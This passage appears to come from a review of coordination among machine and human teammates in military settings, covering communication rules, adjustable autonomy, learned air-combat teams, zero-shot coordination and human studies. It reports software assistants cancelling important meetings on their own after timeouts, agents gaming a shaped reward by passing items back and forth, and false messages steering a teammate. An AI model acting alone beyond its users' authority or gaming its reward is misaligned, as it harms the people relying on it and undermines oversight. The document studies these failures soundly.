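where δ (delta) is the probability that the task really is over and C_n is the cost of a false alarm. If B is only half sure that the contact has left, the left side falls from 6 to 3. With a message cost of 2 and a false-alarm cost of 4, the right side is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so B should not declare the task finished. STEAM offers a weaker message for such cases, a warning that the task may be in trouble, which does not make the others stop.

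Tambe compared teams that used this calculation with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that rarely did. The cautious teams sent at least ten to twenty times as many messages for the same missions. In the attack simulation, the available computer could not simulate companies of more than six cautious helicopters in real time. A reckless company of four got stuck on the way to its battle position because it lacked one message. In a transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages when events went as expected, but it performed badly when the experimenters made the transports late for the rendezvous.

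### Comparing the rule with the best policy

A successful mission does not show that the team sent the right messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, dating from 2002) presents a model for measuring how much reward a team loses by following a given communication rule. The model extends the Dec-POMDP, the standard model of team planning, by adding messages and a penalty for sending them. At each step the members observe, then send messages, then act. A message has value only if it leads to better actions.

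In the model, if sending messages carries no penalty, telling everyone everything is at least as good as any other policy, since the receivers can always act as if they had heard less. If there is a penalty, the best policy depends on the situation. In the test case, two helicopters cross enemy territory with a radar at an unknown point on their route. The escort flies ahead and can destroy the radar. The transport follows low and at half speed to avoid detection, and can climb and speed up once it knows that the radar is gone. The escort has to decide whether to tell the transport that the radar has been destroyed, since the transport may see this for itself.

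The researchers varied the penalty for sending the message and the transport's ability to see the radar's destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each of the 121 combinations, they computed how much reward the team lost compared with a "locally optimal" escort, which works out at the moment of destruction whether sending the message now is better than never sending it.

| Escort's rule | Mean loss | Largest loss |
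|---|---|---|
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Always silent | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |

Compared with either fixed rule, STEAM cut the average loss by about 61 per cent at the low setting and 48 per cent at the medium one, but its worst cases remained poor. The averages give all 121 combinations equal weight, which would not match any real mission.

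The model also explains STEAM's losses. Within one combination of conditions, STEAM either always sends the message or never does, but the message is worth more when the transport still has far to go. If the radar is 2 units along a route of 10, the transport needs 9 more steps with the message and 17 without it. If the radar is at 8, the transport needs 6 more steps with the message and 11 without it. When sending a message carries a high penalty, it may therefore be worth sending only in the first case. STEAM cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses a single figure for miscoordination.

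A full search of all policies found a cleverer solution for conditions in which the transport usually sees the radar destroyed. The escort waits one step after destroying the radar and measures how far the transport has moved. If the transport is still flying slowly, it has missed the event, and the escort communicates only then. Nobody had programmed this inference into the model. But the solution added only 0.011 to the average reward, and each search took over 150 minutes, compared with less than 5 seconds for the locally optimal rule.

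Even the locally optimal calculation grows exponentially with the length of the mission, so Pynadath and Tambe regard STEAM's inequality, which is quick to compute, as a reasonable choice for larger problems. Their results concern a single decision about one message, which always arrives instantly and intact. In the patrol, the message may not arrive, so B would also have to decide whether to repeat it.

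### Passing a decision to a person and taking it back

Asking a question is more demanding than sending other messages because the sender has to wait for the answer. Adjustable autonomy means that a machine changes how much it decides by itself, passing control of a decision to a person and sometimes taking it back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) developed the theory in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, another paper from 2002, after trouble with an office system at the University of Southern California. Each researcher there had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations.

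The first version of the assistant learned from its user's answers which decisions to make alone. When it decided to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The developers then let it act alone after five minutes without a reply. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another, which had generalised too far from a few examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

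To avoid such failures, Scerri and colleagues calculate the value of a decision as its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it. They then compare whole strategies, such as H(5)A, in which the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides for itself if none comes.

Suppose A must choose a new route around a storm. The choice is worth 10 points if the pilot makes it and 7 if A does, and each second of delay reduces the value by 0.5. An answer after t seconds is worth 10 − 0.5t, so asking is better if the pilot answers in less than 6 seconds. If A does not know when the answer will come, it can use the average delay. If the pilot takes 4 seconds on average, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

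If the pilot is as likely to answer in any one second as in any other, A should keep waiting even after 6 seconds without a reply. The delay has already lost 3 points whatever A does next, so deciding at once would yield 7 − 3 = 4. The expected further wait is still 4 seconds, so waiting would yield 10 − 5 = 5. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that when the loss from delay rises steadily and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that was right to ask should go on waiting.

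A should take control back when one of those conditions fails. If the storm gets close and A loses 1 point for each second of waiting instead of 0.5, another 4 seconds would lose 4 points to gain 3, so A should decide. Silence can also be evidence that the link is down. With a working link, waiting gains 3 points at a rate of one answer every 4 seconds, or 0.75 points a second, against the original loss of 0.5. Once A puts the chance of a working link below two-thirds, the expected gain is smaller than the loss, and A should stop waiting. A reaches that point after about 9 seconds of silence if it put the chance at 95 per cent when it asked, or less than 3 seconds if it put it at 80 per cent.

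A machine can also give a person more time to reply. Friday could do this by postponing a meeting, and A could do it by slowing down. If slowing down loses 1 point but cuts the loss from delay to 0.1 points a second, asking is worthwhile for any answer that comes within 20 seconds. Scerri and colleagues found that such a step helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The extra time makes no difference if the person is about to answer anyway or won't answer at all.

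No single strategy was always best, even for the same question, because users replied to Friday in about five minutes at their desks but took about an hour on a handheld device. The revised system chose among strategies by planning ahead. Over months of use it made thousands of these choices, which its developers judged consistently sensible. Conditions are easier in an office than on a patrol, since replies took minutes and colleagues could repair most mistakes.

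### Authority that changes during a mission

A machine can involve a person by handing over a decision completely, giving advice that the person can ignore, or proposing an action and waiting for approval. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, separate the machine's proposal from the action finally carried out, with an evaluation in between that depends on the machine's level of autonomy and the person's attention. For example, a robot's proposal to cross a bridge may count as advice for an attentive operator to accept or reject. If the operator's attention is low, it may lead to a fallback action instead.

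Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary planning model could represent all of this by building the person's response into its probabilities. Their version keeps the approval rules separate, so designers can inspect or change them without rewriting the model of how the robot moves. But it assumes that the planner can observe the person's attention. In the patrol, A would have to infer the pilot's attention over the same unreliable link that made the question difficult.

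For military staff work, Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose to adjust the machine's authority continuously. Their equation for the rate of change is

change in authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

In one simulation, an operator and a decision-support program plan a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city and weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians. Trust starts at 0.40 with a weight of 0.45, shared awareness at 0.25 with a weight of 0.35, and uncertainty at 0.35 with a weight of 0.25. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 0.18, 0.0875 and 0.0875. The uncertainty term is subtracted and cancels the awareness term, so authority initially rises at 0.18 per unit of time.

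In the simulation, the machine's authority rose gradually for the first half-hour. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the machine's role, and the machine abruptly lost its authority. The chosen weights help explain the delay, because uncertainty, which was meant to limit authority, cannot stop its rise until trust or awareness has fallen. At the starting levels of trust and awareness, even an uncertainty of 1.0 would subtract only 0.25 from 0.2675, so authority would still grow. The scenario and its values are hypothetical, so the result describes how the equations behave and does not measure real staff.

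The equation also conflicts with the calculation by Scerri and colleagues. A fast-moving emergency increases both uncertainty and the harm from delay. Uncertainty takes authority away from the machine, while the harm from delay is a reason to let it decide. A designer who wants both effects has to decide which takes priority.

### Wrong numbers and false messages

Someone has to supply numbers for all these methods. STEAM used only low, medium and high values, and took its costs from knowledge of the particular mission. Office staff can record how long people take to answer, but the harm an aircraft risks by revealing its position is hard to measure.

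Rough estimates are often good enough. If miscoordination carries a penalty of 20 and sending a message carries a penalty of 2, the message is worth sending whenever the chance that the partner is unaware exceeds 0.1. An estimate of 0.3 could be badly wrong without changing the decision. If the penalty for sending the message is 8, the chance must exceed 0.4, and a modest error in the same estimate could change the decision. Designers can calculate these break-even points in advance and concentrate their measurements where the decision is close.

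Some errors in estimating τ are systematic, because STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place have the same sensors and therefore see the same things. In the auction example, A's radar could distinguish the small boats in a group and B's could not. A would assume that B had recognised the boats, so it would not send B a message about them.

Errors about the machine's own competence are harder to catch, because the machine uses the same mistaken estimate to decide whether to ask. If A rates its route decisions at 9 when they are really worth 4, it expects to gain only 1 point by asking the pilot and will ask only if it expects an answer within 2 seconds. With a pilot who takes 4 seconds on average, it decides alone and the team gets 4 points instead of 8. The assistant that cancelled the director's meeting acted alone after a similar mistake. Independent tests of the machine's decisions,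 especially in unfamiliar conditions, would give a better estimate of its competence than its own confidence.

Like the auction theorems, these theories assume that partners are honest. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, the escort reports the radar's destruction only when it is certain, and the transport accepts the report at once. A transport that climbs while the radar still works is always lost, so an enemy who controlled the escort's software could destroy the transport with one false message. STEAM has a similar weakness, because one member's announcement can end the whole team's plan.

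One remedy is to treat a message as evidence that could be false, and to compare the expected gain from acting on it with the expected loss. With the radar at 2 units, climbing saves 8 steps if the message is true. If losing the transport is as bad as a delay of 100 steps, climbing is worthwhile only when the chance that the message is false is below 8/108, or about 7 per cent. If the chance is higher, the transport should look for itself or stay low. Asking a person carries the same danger, since anyone who can imitate the pilot's reply can control the decision.

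### Decisions that should not depend on delay

If every decision has a score and every second of waiting subtracts from it, a long enough delay will always justify letting the machine decide. Suppose a decision to fire scores 100 points if the pilot makes it and 60 if A does. If each second of waiting subtracts 0.5 points, A should decide alone whenever the expected wait is more than 80 seconds. An enemy could cause such a wait by jamming the link. If the pilot's score were raised to 1,000, the enemy would only have to jam the link for longer.

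Designers can avoid this by removing certain options from the calculation. Friday's users wanted a guarantee that some decisions would always come to them, so Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints with which a user could forbid or require an action. The planner then looked for the best strategy among those that remained. In the patrol, A could still weigh whether to follow the contact, circle or turn back, but it could not choose to fire without approval, however long the pilot stayed silent. Decisions that law or policy reserves for people need this treatment, because better human judgement is not the only reason for reserving them. The drawback is that the team will sometimes miss a chance, or fail to stop an attack, while it waits for an answer.

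To fully protect the pilot's decision, the constraints must forbid A to fire without approval and also specify how early it must ask and what it must send with the request. If A waits to ask until two seconds before the contact moves out of range, the pilot has no time to examine the evidence.

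## Simulation experiments with learned agents

Exact planning is too slow for most teams, and hand-written coordination rules fail in situations their programmers did not foresee. Engineers can instead train a team in simulation. A computer runs the patrol many thousands of times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the aircraft's policies to make actions that led to good scores more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, or multi-agent reinforcement learning when several agents learn at once. It has produced a simulated fighter pilot that beat a human expert, and simulated teams that divide up roles in combat. But agents trained this way often fail when paired with partners they did not train with.

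### How a team learns from one score

Researchers usually describe the task as a Dec-POMDP, in which each agent sees only part of the situation and the whole team receives one score. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The aircraft fly a simulated mission with their current policies. A policy gives each action a probability, so the aircraft sometimes try something unusual.
2. The simulator awards points, for example 10 when the team identifies a contact.
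3. The training program compares the result with what it expected. It makes the actions that came before a better result more likely, and those before a worse result less likely.
4. The aircraft fly again with the adjusted policies.

Because the score is shared, A gains as much when B identifies a contact as when A does. A can therefore learn to relay a message or wait for B, as long as the simulator includes these actions.

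It also creates the credit-assignment problem of working out whose actions earned the points. Suppose the program expected 6 points and the team got 10. Both aircraft receive 4 points of credit, even if A spent the whole mission circling over empty water, so A will circle more often. The error averages out over many missions, since A also circles in some that go badly, but this takes longer in a larger team, where each member has less effect on the score.

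A critic helps to assign credit over time. It is a second learned function, which estimates how many points the team can still expect from a given situation. The credit for one step is then

credit = reward now + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

where γ (gamma) is a discount slightly below 1. If B moves to a place from which it can relay A's messages, the critic's estimate might rise from 6 to 9. With γ at 0.99, the step earns 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 points, long before anybody identifies the contact. A still receives the same credit for whatever it did during that step.

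Only the training program needs the critic, because the aircraft fly with the policies alone. The critic can therefore use information that the aircraft will not have in flight, such as the contact's true identity and the position of every aircraft, while each policy gets only its own aircraft's observations. Researchers call this central training with separate execution. A widely used version is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which limits how much one round of training can change a policy. Central training contributes to orchestration because the policies adapt to each other while the critic evaluates the whole team's situation.

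Situation assessment takes place inside each policy, whose early layers learn which features of the observations matter. The result is usually a set of internal numbers, which a teammate cannot check or merge with its own estimate as it could with a probability.

At the start of training, an aircraft that acts almost at random may never identify a contact, so it has no success to learn from. Designers often add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, found a typical problem with this in a simulated kitchen, where agents rewarded directly for handing items over could end up passing them back and forth without making progress on the meal. A curriculum avoids some of these problems by starting with an easier version of the task and making it harder as the agents improve.

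In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for simulated dogfights at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The newest agent fights a collection of its predecessors. Once it wins often enough, the program adds a frozen copy of it to the collection and training continues with a new version. Practice against many opponents helps an agent respond to what an enemy is likely to do next, which is the third level of situation assessment. Copies can also act as partners, but the agents then learn to cooperate only with partners that behave like themselves.

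Finally, designers can split a policy into a hierarchy, in which an upper policy chooses a task or role and a lower policy carries it out. Planners use similar task hierarchies, but here the policies are learned. When the upper policy divides the work among several aircraft, it also provides orchestration.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known test of a learned combat pilot is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams, from small companies to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, built software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights without missiles. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres) away, and the damage was greatest at close range.

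In August 2020, the winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, fought a graduate of the U.S. Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and won 5–0. According to DeMay and colleagues, it won mostly with very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met. The pilot survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, which the agent also won. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about one time in 20, so the score alone does not establish a large advantage. The agent's quick wins make a large advantage more plausible, at least against this pilot and under these rules.

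The rules suited software agents better than a human pilot. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, and the agent could adjust its controls 50 times a second. The pilot's virtual-reality headset was meant to display equivalent information, but he had to read it while flying. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features. A real pilot has to find the opponent first and may lose sight of it.

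*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, a hierarchy of learned policies from Lockheed Martin. Three lower policies trained with different rewards. One learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. The rewards for the other two did not depend on getting behind the opponent, so they learned to shoot from any direction, including head-on, and one took riskier shots than the other. An upper policy then learned to choose one of them ten times a second. Against every opponent, the combination won at least as often as the best single policy, and it beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0.

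Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one millionth on different graphics processors. Over thousands of control decisions, these differences grew enough to turn some wins into losses. The team solved the problem by cutting off the later decimal places during training. A radar's measurement errors would be far larger than one millionth, so an agent for a real aircraft would have to be trained with realistic errors.

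The trials showed that a learned policy can manoeuvre at an expert level when it has the exact position of everything, but they did not test teamwork. The wider DARPA programme later moved to flights with full-scale aircraft.

### Team combat beyond visual range

More recent simulations add teammates, radar and long-range missiles. In combat beyond visual range, the aircraft fire at enemies too far away to see. Launching a missile has delayed consequences, because the missile may take half a minute to arrive and the aircraft carries only a few.

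*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-level system for such fights. Each aircraft's observations have separate entries for itself, each ally, each detected enemy and each incoming missile. A network learns how much weight to give the relation between any two entries, such as a missile and a teammate. An upper policy uses the result to assign roles such as "leader" and "supporter". The lower policy then picks one of 12 commands, such as turning 30 degrees towards the target or launching a missile, and an autopilot flies the aircraft.

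The reward has a shared part, for destroyed aircraft and for winning, and a part for each aircraft's own position. Before weighting, the main individual term is

(1 − angle to the nearest enemy ÷ 180°) × e^(−distance ÷ maximum range)

An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy at half the maximum range earns 1 × 0.61 = 0.61. It would earn 0.30 if the enemy were directly to its side. Individual terms like this ease the credit-assignment problem because an aircraft's own flying affects them directly. However, they could draw two teammates towards different enemies when it would be better to attack the same one. Liu and colleagues therefore added a separate training task on target priority, which encourages the aircraft to concentrate their fire.

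The upper policy can change roles only at fixed intervals, so that teammates can rely on each other's roles in between. This slows the response to losses. If the interval is ten seconds and the leader is shot down one second after the roles were set, the supporter keeps its role for another nine seconds. Tambe's STEAM uses hand-written rules that start the search for a replacement as soon as the team detects the loss.

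Liu and colleagues report that DRG-MAPPO won 87 per cent of its simulated fights, more than other learning methods. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) also reports more wins than plain MAPPO, after combining it with evolutionary search and increasingly difficult opponents. Li, Liu and Gao all worked on DRG-MAPPO too, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at the Swiss defence agency Armasuisse, want to use learned teams as a planning aid. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they separated command from control in a team of mixed aircraft to look for promising courses of action in simulation, where failure does no harm. The policies do not have to fly real aircraft for this purpose, but the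 value of the results still depends on the quality of the simulation.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is a free simulator for air combat with up to ten aircraft on each side. Every 0.4 seconds, a policy chooses changes of heading, height and speed, and whether to fire. That makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 2 = 4,050 possible commands for one aircraft and over 16 million combinations for two. On a desktop processor, the faster version simulates 104 seconds of one-on-one combat per second, or more than three months in a day. However, a built-in rule in the standard interface chooses the target and the weapon, so teams that train with it can learn formation and timing but not how to divide targets among themselves, which is a central part of orchestration.

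Sun and Tan also trained a policy only on the F-16 and tested it, without retraining, on four other aircraft, each with its own flight controller. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average, and some of the rest may have been draws. Separating tactics from flight control thus lets some of what a policy has learned carry over to another aircraft.

### What a simulated win rate depends on

A win rate measures how well a policy does against particular opponents in a particular simulator. The 87 per cent reported by Liu and colleagues therefore cannot be compared with the 45.5 per cent reported by Sun and Tan, and neither predicts how often a policy would win in real combat. Simulation is much better for comparing two designs. If both face the same opponents with the same weapons, and one wins clearly more often over many fights, it is the better design under those rules.

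The order could change under different rules. When Sun and Tan changed only the guidance of a simulated missile fired at an F-16 about 16 nautical miles away, the time to impact fell from 36 seconds to 28. A policy that had learned to wait until the last safe moment before turning away from the slower missile would turn too late for the faster one. They call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim it validates the missile model against real weapons.

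Deception is hard to simulate because an enemy can invent new tricks. The scripted opponents in BVR Sim fly and shoot in several styles, from aggressive to standoff, but Sun and Tan list none that creates false radar contacts or jams a data link. Self-play alone does not solve this problem. An agent's copies can discover any trick that the simulator allows, but they cannot create false radar contacts unless the programmers made that possible.

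A team may also depend on radio links in ways that are not apparent in simulation. Liu and colleagues describe their aircraft as acting strictly on local observations, but their formula for choosing roles also includes the overall state of the battle and an average of what all teammates observe. This information is always available when the simulation runs on one computer. Real aircraft would need data links to share it, and jamming might prevent them from agreeing on roles.

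The way a simulator models unreliable links affects what the aircraft learn. If it drops each message independently with a probability of 0.2, three attempts in a row all fail with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the aircraft learn that sending a message three times almost always works. But a jammer blocks all three. The policy would need training with long interruptions, preferably at the worst moments, to learn what to do when repeating a message does not help.

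### Partners from another training run

Even with perfect communication links, two agents that are each good at a task can fail as a team because they learned different habits. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with partners without having trained or agreed on conventions with them beforehand. The agent is usually allowed to learn about its partner during the task. Zero-shot coordination is a stricter version, in which the agents meet with fixed policies and have to work together immediately. Their designers can assume that the partner was also prepared to work with unfamiliar agents.

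Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty of coordinating with a stranger with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and one distinct lever is worth 0.9. Players who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points. If both choose the distinct lever, they get 0.9. The distinct lever would be the better choice at any value above about 0.11.

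In the lever game from "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination, two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that haven't trained together should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play doesn't teach them to. Two copies that train together can settle on, say, the third lever and score a full point every time, so they have no reason to choose the 0.9 lever. A separately trained pair may settle on the seventh, and an agent from one pair then scores nothing when matched with an agent from the other.

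Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play. In each round of training, the program randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable, separately for each player. One player's "third lever" may then be the other's seventh, so a private habit no longer helps. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that the lever that gives a reward of 0.9 has no counterpart the program could swap it with, so both players can still find it. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂), while other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all permitted relabellings φ (phi).

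Suppose patrol aircraft A and B come from different manufacturers and lose contact with each other. Two posts are equally valuable, and the aircraft have no basis for deciding which one each should take. If each chooses at random, they end up at the same post half the time. A meeting point that both already know may be worth less than covering both posts, but like the distinct lever, it is an option both can settle on without communicating.

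Hu and colleagues tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
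| All three together | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four kinds of agent performed almost equally with the partners they had trained with, but the ordinary self-play agents did very badly with unfamiliar ones. One of them hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card". Testing agents only with their training partners would not have revealed this problem.

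The researchers then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two of the agents. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 points with them, and a strong self-play agent averaged 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with other agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Scoring well with unfamiliar machines therefore did not guarantee scoring well with people. Other-play also requires the designers to specify which things are interchangeable, as the colours are in Hanabi, and few things on a battlefield are so exactly interchangeable.

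Another approach is to train an agent with a large variety of simulated partners. Sheng and Paleja argue that variety is not enough when success requires a long chain of actions by different members, because a team that rarely succeeds learns little about who helped. Their method, influence-based team steering, has three stages:

1. They train a pool of varied teams with an extra reward for influence. A second program predicts how likely a teammate is to make an important follow-up move in the next few steps. If an agent's action raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent of a two-member team earns 0.2, before weighting.
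2. They train a predictor to recognise which team in the pool the current game resembles.
3. They train the final agent with a bonus for moving the game towards the style of the better teams. Suppose two teams in the pool have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If the current game goes from resembling them equally to resembling the better one at 80 per cent, its estimated quality rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and the bonus is 0.15.

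The experiments used Overcooked, a cooking game with a shared score, in kitchens for two and three players. In a kitchen where players had to pass ingredients along a line, the method scored 231.7 in pairs, against 198.8 for MEP, an earlier method based on varied partners. In an easier kitchen with ingredients close to the pot, plain self-play scored highest, at 800.9 against 775.7.

Thirty people then played with the agents, ten each paired with a machine and twenty in teams of two people and one machine. Sheng and Paleja compared their method with two earlier ones in three kitchens and at both team sizes. They report statistically significant gains in four of these twelve comparisons. With two people, for example, their method scored 479.1 in one kitchen, against 435.1 and 423.0 for the earlier methods. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.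 The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, and players could not talk, so the study did not test teamwork under time pressure or over a radio.

### Software teams and language models

A team of machines can also consist entirely of software. Defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States set up CAGE Challenge 4, a public contest in which five software agents defend a simulated military network. Each agent watches its own part of the network, and the team loses points when an intruder disrupts the work of ordinary users. At each step, an agent can send the others only an eight-bit message, which can take 256 values. The bits have no built-in meaning, so the defenders need a shared code. Each entrant supplies all five agents, so they can work out a code in advance. Defenders from different entrants would have to choose among equally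 good codes without prior agreement, as in the problem of the levers.

Language models can read a description of the task and think about what a stranger would do, which might give them an advantage here. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small games. In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can tell the second player which it is by switching a light on or off, without losing points. The second player guesses the animal, and the team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that the second player sees the animal directly.

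Without an agreement about the light, a guess is right half the time and the expected score is zero. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code was arbitrary, but it still turned on the light for a cat. GPT-5.2, as the second player, decided that a light naturally meant a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. When GPT-5.2 played first, it removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases, but in only about 5 per cent when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It evidently expected the copy to find the same code natural, although the models showed no such consistency.

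GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Larger models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B chose the safe option, while a much larger model from the same family did not. Newer models also had mixed results. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short principle to the instructions, telling the models to avoid any signal that had an equally good alternative. In the animal game, the models now consistently removed the wall. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Like other-play, the principle discourages private habits, and different developers could adopt it without training their agents together. But it made the models too cautious in games where they could have built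 up a code over several rounds.

Language models can also stand in for human partners during training and testing, because people are slow and expensive to recruit. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) compared models with people in a hunting game. Two hunters can catch a stag together for 5 points each, or each can catch a hare alone for 1 point. If a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, the stag is worth trying when the partner's chance of joining is above one in five. Thirty participants and two expert judges had chosen between stag and hare in 15 situations, and the models answered the same questions from a description of the distances.

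Justus and Baber measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two larger models reached about 0.6 with the experts, while the human participants reached only 0.07 with them. These models are therefore reasonable substitutes for an expert but poor ones for a typical participant. Training with them could prepare an agent for partners who are more consistent than real people. When the models were told to be cautious or bold, their choices varied more and came closer to the range of human behaviour.

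The kitchen experiments allow a direct comparison of such stand-ins with real people. Sheng and Paleja paired their agents with GPT-5-mini, instructed to play an agreeable, an extraverted or a neurotic partner. In the two-player version of the kitchen with the long line, their method beat MEP by 107 per cent with these partners. With real people in the same kitchen, their method scored 251.4 and MEP 217.0, a gain of 16 per cent. The gain with simulated learned partners had been almost the same, at 16.5 per cent. In this one kitchen, testing with language models gave the correct ranking of the two methods but greatly exaggerated the difference.

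## Laboratory experiments and surveys with people

People affect a team in ways that simulated partners do not reproduce. A player may dislike a partner even though they score well together, and an operator may stop checking a program that is usually right. To study such reactions, researchers give volunteers a task with a machine and record what they do and how they rate the machine. The volunteers are often students or members of the public, and a session lasts minutes or hours, whereas a military crew may work with the same machines for months.

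### A good score with an unpopular partner

When members of a board-game club played Hanabi with the other-play agent, Hu and colleagues recorded only the score. In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues also asked people what they thought of such a partner, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. The team came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (a defence research centre) and the U.S. Air Force.

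Each of 29 adults played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that follow common human conventions. The players did not know which partner was which. Siu and colleagues expected the other-play agent to score higher and players to prefer it, because it had been trained to play with unfamiliar partners.

Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71 per cent of the time). But the players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood its intentions. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well.

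With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Many of the players considered themselves experienced, and SmartBot was more likely than the learned agent to share experienced players' conventions. Scores rose between the first set of games and the second, so people were still adapting when the experiment ended. A crew that trained with the learned agent for weeks might understand it better.

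*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 241 people and eight agents, one of which moved at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. This time, some learned agents received ratings among the highest. They were trained with off-belief learning, which starts with an agent that acts only on what the cards and hints reveal, without assuming any private code. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the previous one. The 2021 players' dislike of one particular learned agent therefore does not extend to learned agents in general.

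SmartBot and the other-play agent received comparable ratings in 2025. Siu and colleagues consider this consistent with their earlier result, but the players in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The difference may be because everyone in 2021 compared these two agents directly, while each person in 2025 was given a random pair out of eight. Whatever the reason, the preference for hand-written rules is less certain than it seemed.

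The larger study also confirmed that a good score does little to make players like a partner. Excluding the random agent, the correlation between the team's score and the player's rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Visible blunders seem to matter more. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the presses that followed a card played by the agent, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable, although such moves are rare.

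Siu and colleagues also estimated that the rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale if discards of cards the agent should have known were playable became more frequent by one percentage point. This estimate extends well beyond the observed range, because no agent except the random one made such discards in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves when playing with other machines.

Some good manoeuvres look like mistakes. In the patrol, A might turn away from the unknown contact to get a better radar angle, and the pilot might think it had malfunctioned and order it back. Designers can train the aircraft to avoid manoeuvres that look irrational, which rules out some good ones, or they can have it explain its manoeuvres.

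### Measuring the team as well as the mission

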